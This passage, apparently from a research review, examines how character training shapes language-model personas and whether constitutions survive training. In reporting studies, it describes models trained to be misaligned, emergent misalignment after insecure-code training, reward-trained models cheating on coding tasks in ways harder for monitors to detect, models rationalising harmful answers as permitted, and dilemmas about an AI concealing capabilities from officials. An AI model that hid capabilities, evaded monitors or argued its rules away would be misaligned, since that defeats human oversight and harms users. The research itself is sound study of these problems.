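The second equation gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. Suppose model A, as a judge, puts 70% of its trust in itself and 30% in model B, while B puts 60% in A and 40% in itself. A's score then has to equal 0.7 times its own score plus 0.6 times B's, so A gets two thirds of the total and B gets one third. A plain average of the two judges would give A 65%. On EigenBench's Elo scale, a model with twice another's score is 120 points ahead.

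Chang and colleagues found that the results agreed closely with human judgments of the same models. However, the weighting assumes that a model that fits a constitution well is also good at judging whether other models do. The researchers think this is plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking. The assumption is odd for a constitution about quietly misleading people, because the most deceptive models' judgments would then get the most weight.

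### Eleven models on eleven constitutions

*Side Effects of Character Training* used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 11 versions of it, each trained on one of Maiya and colleagues' constitutions. The paper calls the flourishing persona "goodness". It also included Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro so that the group would have several capable judges. All the models responded to dilemmas about AI risk, such as whether to hide an unauthorised capability that saves lives. The main text describes the trained models as those Maiya and colleagues released, but an appendix lists checkpoints from the end of DPO, so it is unclear whether they had been through the introspective stage.

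In the 11 by 11 matrix of results, each column is a trained model and each row is a constitution that the judges applied to every model. The diagonal cells measure how well each model fits its own constitution, and the other cells measure side effects. If preference training turned every constitution into the same persona, all the columns would be identical, and a model trained to be poetic would be no more poetic than one trained to be mathematical.

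The columns clearly differed. Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 Elo points over the original Qwen. If all judges agreed and never declared a tie, a lead of that size would mean winning 71% of direct comparisons with the original. The table converts some individual cells in the same way.

| Trained on | Judged on | Elo gain over the original | Equivalent win rate |
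|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +241 | 80% |
| Humour | Humour | +226 | 79% |
| Mathematical | Mathematical | +223 | 78% |
| Misalignment | Misalignment | +115 | 66% |
| Goodness | Goodness | +15 | 52% |
| Sarcasm | Misalignment | +140 | 69% |
| Misalignment | Sarcasm | +52 | 57% |

The gain for goodness was small, and the other ten constitutions all lowered a model's goodness score. The study attributes this to saturation, since Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, which left its score much more room to fall than to rise. The ten models are alike in scoring lower, but they could all drop by the same amount and still keep every difference between them. Learning to imitate the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, could also have contributed to the drop.

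Even training on the loving constitution lowered a model's score for goodness, and training on the goodness constitution lowered its score for being loving. In Maiya and colleagues' trait test, the same two personas looked broadly similar. Both results can be right, because the trait test uses short descriptions of interaction style and everyday prompts, whereas EigenBench uses full constitutions and dilemmas about AI risk. The goodness constitution favours harsh truths and open disagreement, while the loving one favours answers that avoid harshness. Two assistants could both be warm towards a user who asks for a recipe and still disagree about how bluntly to reject a bad plan.

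The matrix shows that the models acquired distinct traits, but we can't calculate from it what share of the intended difference between them survived, because most cells have no target score. For example, the mathematical constitution doesn't specify how remorseful the model should be.

### Sarcasm and misalignment

On the misalignment constitution, the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original model, and the model trained to be misaligned scored 115 points above it. A 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of direct comparisons, so it is safer to conclude that the two looked about equally misaligned than that the sarcastic model was worse.

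The sarcastic constitution describes a witty assistant that mocks nonsense. If that requires no extra malice, the two models should have been at least 115 points apart on this row, but they were only 25 apart and in the wrong order. The pair therefore kept less than 5% of the intended variance on this trait. This is a fair example of partial compression, but it involves only two of the 11 models and one of the 11 rows. The mathematical and sycophantic models still had strong traits of their own.

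This kind of coupling reduces the number of ways models can differ. If nobody could make a model sarcastic without also making it seem malicious, developers couldn't build a sarcastic assistant with good intentions. They could still choose how much of both traits to give a model, so their models might differ a great deal in that respect.

The judges may also have created some of the coupling. In one dilemma, a traffic-control system has to decide whether to conceal its growing powers from city officials. The sarcastic model's response is joking throughout, saying for example that nothing "says 'ethical governance'" like becoming an autonomous traffic dictator. A human reader would probably take this as ridicule of the plan, but the judge treated it as a recommendation and rated it an excellent fit for several misalignment criteria. In another dilemma, the judge treated the sarcastic model's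 suggestion to install a proper fail-safe as an attempt to shift responsibility.

Other evidence suggests that the link isn't only a misunderstanding. The study also tested three versions of a larger Qwen model that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. All three scored higher than the original on sarcasm and lower on goodness. Their misalignment scores were almost identical, even though the datasets covered different subjects. But each dataset consisted of harmful advice, so they already had the most important feature in common.

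### The same constitutions as prompts

The researchers built a second matrix by putting each constitution in Qwen's prompt without changing the model's weights. Prompting worked well for humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm, but much less well for the loving and misaligned personas. The mathematical prompt lowered the model's mathematical score by 26 points, whereas training had raised it by 223.

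The misalignment prompt raised Qwen's goodness score. In a dilemma where it could help another AI hide altered training logs, the model argued for transparency and offered an honest alternative. Its earlier safety training seems to have led it to resist the malicious instructions. Two prompts with opposite aims therefore both raised the goodness score, which is the kind of result people mean when they say every constitution produces the same assistant.

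DPO on the misalignment constitution did make the model more misaligned, so the resistance came from Qwen's earlier training, and further preference training could overcome it. In the prompted matrix, sarcasm was not linked to misalignment. The judges found the prompted model's irony theatrical and did not mistake it for concealed malice. The wording of the sarcastic constitution therefore does not necessarily create the link.

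However, prompts do not generally erase differences between personas. Chang and colleagues tested each of five language models with no instructions and with utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate instructions. The instructions explained 79% of the variance in the models' scores, and the underlying model explained 21%.

### Training on five countries' values

National values are a harder case than sarcasm, because two countries differ in degree on most questions. In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released PLURAL, a dataset based on a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept only the questions about how people should behave or what they should pursue. They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas. In one, a factory worker's colleagues plan an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. Each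 dilemma has a preferred response, which argues for the choice that fits the person's survey answers, and a rejected response, which argues for an alternative.

Most of the national differences remained after this step. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from with 89.4% accuracy using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the generated responses, compared with 20% by chance. The spread of values within each country was also close to the original.

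Agarwal and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using DPO with β = 0.1 and about 18,000 preference pairs for each. They tested the copies with a different framework, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness, respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and an AI judge rated every answer from 1 to 7. A model's profile is its average rating on each of the nine dimensions.

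Training brought every model closer to its target country. The average error fell least for Japan (15.7%) and most for India (27.7%). In blind comparisons with the original Llama, human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country 66% of the time.

### How the 18% was calculated

An appendix to PLURAL compares the distances between countries with the distances between models. If $\mu_{a,d}$ is country $a$'s score on dimension $d$, the distance between countries $a$ and $b$ is the average gap over the nine dimensions:

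$$D(a,b) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \left|\mu_{a,d} - \mu_{b,d}\right|$$

The average distance between pairs of the five countries was 0.494. The average between pairs of the five trained models was 0.089, or 18% of that. Moving nine answers in 100 by one point on the seven-point scale would produce a distance of about 0.089.

Because the gaps between the models are small, most of the improvement in accuracy was probably a shift that all five models shared. India's error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. Replacing the Indian model with another can't change India's error by more than the distance between the two models. If the Indian model is about as far from the others as the average pair, the Japanese or Brazilian model would have reduced India's error by at least 0.272, three quarters of the gain. The human evaluation can't separate this shift from national character either, since nobody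 compared the Indian model with the Japanese one.

The 18% is uncertain for several reasons. The countries' scores come from surveys of middle managers and the models' scores come from an AI judge's ratings of advice, so the scales are different even though both run from 1 to 7. The original Llama's error for India was more than twice the average distance between countries, so some of the error may reflect how the two scales line up. The models would also look more compressed if the judge avoided the ends of its scale, while random variation in wording would make them look less compressed.

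The training data and the test also cover different topics. PLURAL's pairs come from a general survey about family, work, religion and politics, while GLOBE covers questions such as whether to reward employees equally or by merit. A model could learn its country's survey answers perfectly and still not reproduce the managers' scores, so 100% may not have been achievable.

To rule out the data as the limiting factor, Agarwal and colleagues replaced DPO with SFT on the preferred responses. SFT kept 23% of the distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two, which shows that PLURAL contains more national variety than DPO extracted. But they report only one pass for DPO, so the fair comparison is 18% for DPO against 23% for SFT, and some of the rise to 30% came from longer training. DPO made the compression a little worse, but SFT also lost more than two thirds of the distance.

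### Why personas stayed apart and countries did not

The contrast between the two sets of results is slightly weaker than it looks, because they measure different things. The persona studies show that a trained model gains its own trait, whereas PLURAL measures what fraction of the intended gap between countries remains. Eleven personas could each move in the right direction and still end up much closer together than their constitutions specified. Still, the gains for sycophancy and humour were large enough that the personas seem unlikely to have been compressed as severely as the countries.

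The starting model does not explain the difference. Maiya et al. and Agarwal et al. both trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using DPO with β = 0.1. Qwen 2.5 7B changed a great deal in one experiment and very little in the other. It gained an average of 156 Elo points on the persona constitutions, but training it on PLURAL's Brazilian data reduced its error by only 6.7%.

The models hardly moved on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training prevented them from shifting, because matching some countries would have meant endorsing unequal rights to work. But one or two fixed dimensions can't account for the whole effect. If the differences between countries were spread evenly over the nine dimensions, losing two completely would still leave 78% of the distance.

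A shared teacher is also a weak explanation for the loss of differences. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred answers for every persona, whereas three different models wrote PLURAL's. If a common author were enough to erase differences, the personas should have become more alike than the models trained on PLURAL. PLURAL's pairs should also have cancelled out much of the writers' style, since the same models wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers.

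The constitutions were further apart than the countries. Maiya and colleagues chose personas that were almost caricatures, while the average gap between two countries was less than half a point on the seven-point scale. But a small difference does not by itself lower the share that survives training. If training kept half of every difference, it would keep half of a small one too. Small differences lower the share only when something else outweighs them, such as a large shift common to all the models, or a vote that has the same majority in both countries.

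The strength of the signal is a more convincing explanation. The pairs for the sarcastic persona all favour a sarcastic answer over an ordinary one, whereas a national dataset combines 100 people who disagree with one another. Where two countries share a majority answer, DPO at a small β can push both models close to it and erase most of the difference between them. SFT should better preserve the proportions of each answer, and it did keep somewhat more of the distance between countries.

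PLURAL's prompts may weaken the signal further. Most mention the person's circumstances, such as a village in Zimbabwe or a job in a Brazilian town, and a model could learn to associate the national values with those details. GLOBE's dilemmas contain none, so the model might answer them much as it did before training.

The persona tests were also closer to the models' training than the country tests were. *Side Effects of Character Training* judged each model on the constitution that had shaped its training answers, while the PLURAL models had to generalise from one theory of culture to another. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to test the country models on held-out questions from the original survey, or the personas on traits not covered by their constitutions.

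### Different wording, similar labels

The differences between two constitutions can also disappear before training starts, if a judge uses them to label the same pairs of answers. DPO learns only which answer the judge preferred. If a constitution about prudence and another about family loyalty both favour the response that asks how many months of rent a sister's savings would cover, that pair teaches the model the same thing under either constitution.

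This can happen often even when the two constitutions conflict. Suppose each applies to a random 30% of the pairs, and the judge makes its default choice on the rest. On 49% of the pairs neither constitution applies, so the labels match. On another 42% only one applies, and if it agrees with the judge's default choice half the time, the labels match on a further 21% of all pairs. Both apply on the remaining 9%, and even if the constitutions disagree every time there, the two sets of labels are still 70% identical.

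Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined this relationship from the other direction, starting with people's choices between pairs of answers and having language models propose principles to explain them. A model then applied each principle to each new pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. Either a language model that read the whole list or a simple rule, such as a majority vote among the principles, then predicted which answer people had preferred.

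Principles with quite different content could predict people's choices equally well. Many of the principles applied to almost no pairs, and many of the broader ones were so vague that the judge had to decide what they meant. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of combining the same principles, a language-model judge and a majority vote, which agreed on 73.4% of the pairs. Agreement rose to 78.4% after they made the principles clearer and more widely applicable.

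A written constitution only partly determines each label. The judge also has to decide which principle matters most when two conflict, and what to do when none applies. Judges differ in how they do this. When two models applied the same principle to the same pair, they chose the same answer 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% within a single model. If a developer uses one judge for many constitutions, all the resulting datasets will share that judge's way of handling these cases.

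However, the study does not show that differently worded constitutions produce the same labels. The language-model judge predicted only about 65% of people's choices correctly, where chance is 50%. Labels from two constitutions could each match people's choices 65% of the time and still agree with each other on as few as 30% of pairs, if their errors never overlapped. Clifford and colleagues also didn't train any models on the reconstructed labels, so it is an inference that similar labels would produce similar personas.

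The mechanism applies best to pipelines like the one in *Constitutional AI*, where a judge chooses between two existing answers. If both are cautious and polite, the judge cannot pick a bold or sarcastic one under any constitution. In Open Character Training, the teacher writes a new answer with the constitution in its instructions, so the constitution directly shapes the text. This may be one reason the 11 personas were so easy to tell apart, and it suggests that a developer who wants a constitution to have a large effect should use it to write the answers as well as to judge them.

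## Telling learned character from an inherited or surface persona

A model that gives careful, kindly advice on every topic and in every wording has a coherent profile, but nobody can tell from the profile alone where it came from. The model may have learned it from a constitution, or may already have had it after pretraining or earlier tuning. Or training may have changed only how the model talks, so that it sounds kinder but makes the same choices as before.

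Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained a model on a constitution based on Aristotle's ethics. They then asked it about 100 statements chosen to reveal sympathy with virtue ethics. It took the virtue-ethical side on 90% of them, compared with 93% before training, so the 90% alone is not evidence that the training worked.

### The persona selection model

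In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe a hypothesis under which inherited personas would be common. To predict text well, a base model must learn to imitate the people who wrote it and the characters in it, including fictional robots and earlier chatbots. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, someone using a chatbot is mostly talking to that character.

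The hypothesis predicts how the effects of narrow training will spread. Each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This would explain a surprising result by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to slip security flaws into code. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too. Writing insecure code on request suggests only that someone follows instructions, and the wider misalignment disappeared when the training prompts openly requested insecure code, although the code was essentially the same.

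Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, so training seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues also point to models that describe themselves as human. One Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

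A strict version of the hypothesis treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence. The base model starts with a probability $P(c)$ for each character $c$, and every training answer $y_i$ to a prompt $x_i$ favours the characters most likely to have given it:

$$P(c \mid \text{data}) \propto P(c)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose a base model initially assigns 90% probability to a standard helpful assistant and 1% to a bold adviser. If each training answer is twice as likely to come from the bold adviser, ten answers turn odds of 1 to 90 into about 11 to 1 in the bold adviser's favour. If each answer is 1% more likely to come from the bold adviser, the same change takes about 700 answers. If half the answers favour the bold adviser and half count equally against it, the odds stay at 1 to 90.

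The same mechanism could therefore produce distinct characters when the data is vivid and consistent, and a shared, inherited character when the data is mild or conflicting. That would fit the findings that the 11 trained personas stayed recognisably distinct, while the five countries in PLURAL lost most of the distance between them.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant that the model would calculate a dice probability, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the experiment, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Pure text prediction would not favour the outcome the Assistant would like. Either the Assistant's preferences had affected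 how the model wrote the user's message, or the network had acquired preferences of its own.

It is unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. The network might be a neutral engine that simulates the Assistant, or it might have goals of its own that the Assistant persona hides. Evidence from inside the network could be biased. If patterns carried over from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers would mostly find patterns that support the hypothesis that the character comes from pretraining.

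Some behaviour looks unlike that of any human character, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or dropping safety rules in response to a string of gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the network portraying its character badly. The explanation is plausible for each case, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since bad portrayal could explain almost any strange behaviour.

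If the hypothesis is right, even a carefully taught character is partly inherited. A constitution can still affect which character training selects, so we have to ask whether training with a different constitution would have selected a different one.

### How firmly the default persona holds

Selecting a character doesn't guarantee that a model will stay in it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues identified a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far each is operating as its default Assistant. Pushing a model's activity towards the Assistant end reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour, while pushing it away made the model more likely to identify as something else. According to Marks and colleagues, the axis already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

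Movement along this axis predicted "persona drift", in which a model slips out of character into harmful or bizarre behaviour. Drift often occurred when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Keeping activity along the axis within a fixed range made the models more stable in these conversations. The researchers conclude that post-training steers models towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it".

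A profile based on single questions may therefore describe only how a model starts a conversation. Someone who has confided in it for an hour may be talking to a rather different character. But the axis can't show whether constitutions survive training, because two Assistants with opposite views on the sister's bakery could be at the same point on it.

### Four criteria

We can look for learned character using four criteria:

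- Dependence on the input: a different constitution produces a correspondingly different character.
- Extension to new cases: the character appears in situations that training did not cover.
- Stability: the character survives contrary instructions, awkward conversations and further training.
- Effect on decisions: the character changes what the model chooses, as well as how it talks.

The table shows what to expect from each of the three possible origins of a profile.

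| | Depends on the input | Extends to new cases | Stable | Affects decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inherited persona | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surface style | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No |

A compressed persona can extend to new cases, withstand pressure and guide decisions just as well as a taught character. Only dependence on the input distinguishes the two, so it is the only criterion that directly tests for compression. We can then use the effect on decisions to judge whether models differ in more than phrasing.

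### Dependence on the input

On average, the 11 Qwen models in the EigenBench matrix moved clearly towards their own constitutions, as this criterion requires. But traits that a model already had, such as Qwen's goodness, are poor tests of learned character.

Arbitrary preferences avoid this problem, because a model is unlikely to have inherited them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and American companies to foreign ones. The original model rarely made these choices, but the trained models almost always did.

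The researchers wrote three constitutions with the same five rules but different reasons for following them. One gave no reason, one said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the American rationale cited benefits to America. So the models' stated reasons also depended on their constitutions.

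A model's dependence on its training input is weak evidence of learned character by itself, because a model that had only memorised its training answers or learned a new speaking style would also depend completely on that input. The change also has to match what the constitution asks for. For example, training Qwen on a sarcastic constitution raised its misalignment score, an effect that came from the constitution but was presumably unintended.

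A model can also fail this test and still have the trait. For example, the Aristotelian model sided with virtue ethics, but we can't attribute that to its constitution.

### Extension to new cases

Del Pinal and colleagues tested how far a constitution's influence spreads beyond the examples used to teach it. They started with a Mistral 7B model that they had trained to be helpful but not safe, and wrote four constitutions. Under the consequentialist one, the model should judge actions by their results, and under the deontological one, based on Kant, it should follow duties that hold whatever the results. Under the virtuous one, it should reason and act excellently, and under the subordinate one, adapted from Aristotle's account of natural slavery, it should serve goals that humans set.

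A larger model criticised and rewrote harmful answers according to each constitution, and the researchers used the results for SFT. Every training set had 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the broad sets, but only harassment or only illegal acts in each narrow set.

The original model gave harmful answers to 92% of the test requests. The trained models did much better, even after narrow training:

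| Harmful answers | Broad set | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Virtuous | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The researchers removed examples about weapons from the harassment set, but the models trained on it still gave harmful answers to only 32% to 44% of requests in the chemical and biological category, compared with 98% for the original model.

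All four constitutions recommend refusing such requests, so these results could come from a single "good assistant" persona that any of them would bring out. To check, the researchers asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training examples. An AI judge recorded whether each answer supported the ethical view the statement tested. The table shows how often each model supported the view that matched its own constitution.

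| Support for own view | Before training | Broad set | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist (utilitarianism) | 61% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| Deontological (deontology) | 63% | 63% | 96% | 94% |
| Virtuous (virtue ethics) | 93% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Subordinate (deference to authority) | 57% | 33% | 68% | 63% |

Training might make a model agree more with every view, so the researchers also calculated how much further each model moved towards the view it was trained on than towards the other three. Broad consequentialist training raised support for utilitarianism by 21 percentage points and lowered support for the other views by an average of 28.1, a difference of 49.1 points. The difference was 20.4 points for the broad deontological model, whose support for deontology stayed level while its support for utilitarianism fell by 45 points, and −0.4 for the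 virtuous model.

The broad subordinate model scored 16.7, but this was because it hedged so often that its support for all four views fell, and its support for deference happened to fall least. It openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deference. After narrow training, the averages were 37.5 for the deontological models, 33.9 for the consequentialist ones, 3.7 for the subordinate ones and 3.4 for the virtuous ones.

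Two of the four constitutions thus produced clearly different characters from the same starting model, which is hard to reconcile with complete compression into one persona. The size of the difference depended on the training examples. On statements about utilitarianism, the consequentialist and deontological models differed by 66 points after broad training, 49 after training on harassment, and only 15 after training on illegal acts.

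These are professed beliefs, however, and a model that says it is a utilitarian may not choose like one. The rewritten training answers may also have used their constitution's vocabulary, such as references to duties or overall welfare. If so, the spread to new statements could have been partly a change in wording.

Del Pinal and colleagues also discuss mixing training examples from different constitutions, though they didn't train a model this way. A developer could take the safest examples on cybercrime from the virtuous constitution and the safest on misinformation from the deontological one. The resulting model might do very well on a general safety test, but it would be hard to predict which ethical view would guide it on bullying. The researchers call this a possible "ethical Frankenstein" and suggest that models trained on many people's pooled judgments may already be like this.

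The main problem with this criterion is that inherited characters should extend very well beyond the training examples. If a base model can already portray a utilitarian, a few hundred examples may be enough to select that character, along with beliefs the examples never mentioned. A trait that training had to build from nothing might not extend as far. Extension is therefore better evidence that a model has a character than that the character came from its constitution.

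### Stability

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their 11 personas were only roles that the model could drop. They collected answers to 500 prompts, then collected them again with one of eight instructions to break character added. One of these told the model to ignore any notion of role-play and respond in a way true to its real identity. They then used a classifier trained on the original answers to predict the persona behind each new one.

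Models given a persona through a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity towards a persona, was much more robust in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained personas were the most robust on average.

In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The original model's ordinary answer made the trained model more likely to continue in the same voice. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

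| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After DPO and introspective SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Adding SFT on the model's own reflections and conversations made the persona considerably harder to dislodge than DPO alone did. But the classifier could use any cue that distinguished the personas, including jokes and rhymes. Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing manner more than content. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic when told to be itself has a stable tone, but its advice might be less stable.

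*Side Effects of Character Training* tested Qwen models trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, prompting each model with the loving, sarcastic and misaligned constitutions in turn. The researchers then calculated how much of the variance in EigenBench scores across the nine combinations came from the training and how much from the prompt.

| Constitution | Due to training | Due to the prompt |
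|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's misaligned and sarcastic traits, but prompts had little effect on the loving model. The study attributes this difference to Qwen's pretraining or its earlier safety training. If that is right, the most stable of the three characters was also the one that Qwen's earlier training most favoured.

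The 78.5% share, like any such share, depends on how different the models and the prompts are, so it is not a general measure of how firmly training fixes a character. Chang and colleagues' experiment with prompted models gave nearly the reverse split. If three models were nearly identical, training's share would be close to zero, however firmly each one kept to its character.

The two shares in each row also add up to 100%, so they don't account for an interaction, where a prompt changes one trained model but not another. A difference in robustness between the loving and misaligned models would be such an interaction. The loving prompt's effect on the misaligned model is therefore better evidence of that difference than the percentages are.

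Stability can also be a defect. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided Llama models kept their defaults because they had largely lost their steerability. A person of firm character can still argue the other side in a debate, so a stability test should also check that the model can portray someone else when a user asks it to.

### Effect on decisions

Attitudes to risk make a good test of decisions, because researchers can calculate what a given attitude implies. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted models to be moderately cautious with money and other resources. Their reason was that a misaligned AI which dislikes gambles might accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of risking a rebellion. They defined the attitude with a formula for how much the model should value $x$ dollars:

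$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

Under this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth a guaranteed $38, so the model should prefer a guaranteed $40. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the model should prefer it to a guaranteed $5. A model that had only learned to avoid gambles would wrongly take the $5.

Dhoot and colleagues described risk aversion in 12 constitutions, in statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They trained two Gemma and two Qwen models on open-ended situations, none of which included a menu of two options with numerical probabilities. During training, a frozen copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt scored the answers of the model being trained (the student), which learned to answer as that copy would. On menus of gambles, the Gemma students nearly matched the prompted copies, but the Qwen students improved much less.

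The researchers then changed the form of the decision by placing it within a larger piece of work, having the model act through a software tool, or asking it to divide a budget freely. The best Qwen students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained directly on menus of gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. Without a menu, the menu-trained models often still answered in their training format and staked the whole budget on the gamble. The constitution had taught the Qwen students something closer to an attitude, rather than how to handle one kind of question, as the menu training had.

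The result is weaker for Gemma, where the models trained on menus did at least as well as the best student. Reporting the best of 12 students also overstates how well the method works. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also came to prefer immediate reward more strongly, although the aim was to change only their attitude to risk.

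In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four small models towards either "thinking" (logic and consistency) or "feeling" (personal values and concern for others), two categories from the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire. Training barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tests of reading, science and arithmetic, but it did change their judgments. When asked to interpret indirect replies, the original Llama 3.2 3B called 23.9% of them unclear, compared with 2.7% for the thinking version and 72.4% for the feeling version. When recommending films, the feeling version asked for more information in 74.8% of its responses, and the thinking version in 5.9%.

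What the models professed and what they chose did not always move together. Prompts changed the answers to the personality questionnaire more than training did. In a task about choosing between machines with uncertain rewards, training had the larger effect:

| Llama 3.2 3B picks the less-tested machine | No prompt | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Feeling version | 31.3% | 66.3% |

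The study presents the feeling version's result under the opposing prompt as an example of a persistent tendency, but about 70% of the effect of training disappeared under that prompt. The feeling version was 43 percentage points below the original model without a prompt, and 12.3 points below it when both had the thinking prompt. The study also gives an example in which the opposing prompt reversed the trained tendency.

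A change in a model's choices after training need not come from the intended character. It isn't obvious why a concern for other people's feelings should make a model avoid a machine it knows little about. Training on any set of preference pairs may disturb unrelated choices, so the convincing effects are those that follow from the trait. For example, the constitution for Maiya and colleagues' misaligned persona asks for plausible but misleading advice, and the Llama model with this persona scored 41.9% on a science test, down from 59.2% before the training. The Llama model with the loving persona scored 58.4%.

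This criterion can also be too strict, because some traits mostly affect how an assistant says things. An assistant may have learned to be witty without changing its advice about a bakery.

### When later training rewards misbehaviour

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a taught character would survive training that rewards the opposite behaviour. They taught gpt-oss-20b their constitutions, which included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems. Under the same reinforcement learning, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% at that point, and by 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's.

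Rewarding the models for following their constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, to 65% after 120 steps. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted the change about as well as the others. The delay didn't depend on that rule, so it is only weak evidence that the models had learned to care about harm.

The character training did affect how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of such answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers after the same reward training. Character training may have taught the models to consult their rules before answering, so that when the reward favoured harmful answers, they learned to conclude that the rules allowed those answers.

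In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, and the character-trained models still learned to cheat. On some tasks, their cheating was harder for automated monitors to detect than the original model's. Some other parts of the character lasted better. The character-trained models still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike those in training. After the training on disguised requests, their rate of lying rose very little compared with the original's. Their preference for America, however, often weakened.

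A character can therefore withstand one kind of pressure and give way to another. Maiya and colleagues' personas resisted instructions to stop role-playing, but nobody rewarded them for stopping.

### Preferences shared between personas

Researchers can also look inside a network for something all its personas share. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict which tasks the default Assistant would prefer. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured preferences at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

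The researchers then prompted the model with other personas and applied the same probe. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. This correlation is weak, explaining about 6% of the variance, but a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one.

In Gemma, the researchers also added the probe's direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Across six personas, this could raise the share of choices for a given task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended conversations, adding the direction made the evil persona appear more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian.

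Different personas apparently share some of the internal machinery for representing a task as attractive, even when they disagree about which tasks are attractive. A shared representation is therefore not evidence that the preferences themselves have been compressed.

The overlap was only partial, since each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. The researchers also found no clear set of preferences common to all the personas. If a single hidden agent were behind every persona, its preferences might appear in all of them, although they might not show up in choices between everyday tasks. Most of these personas came from prompts, but the researchers saw similar transfer between fine-tuned personas in Llama 3.1 8B.

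### If character is only stable behaviour

Someone could object that the origin of a character doesn't matter. People inherit much of their temperament, and nobody calls a woman's patience fake because she was born with it. On this view, a model's character is just behaviour that is stable and predictable across many situations. Del Pinal and colleagues come close to this position when they explain why character matters. They write that if a social policy institution acquires an agent advertised as utilitarian, the agent should be reliably utilitarian in a wide range of situations.

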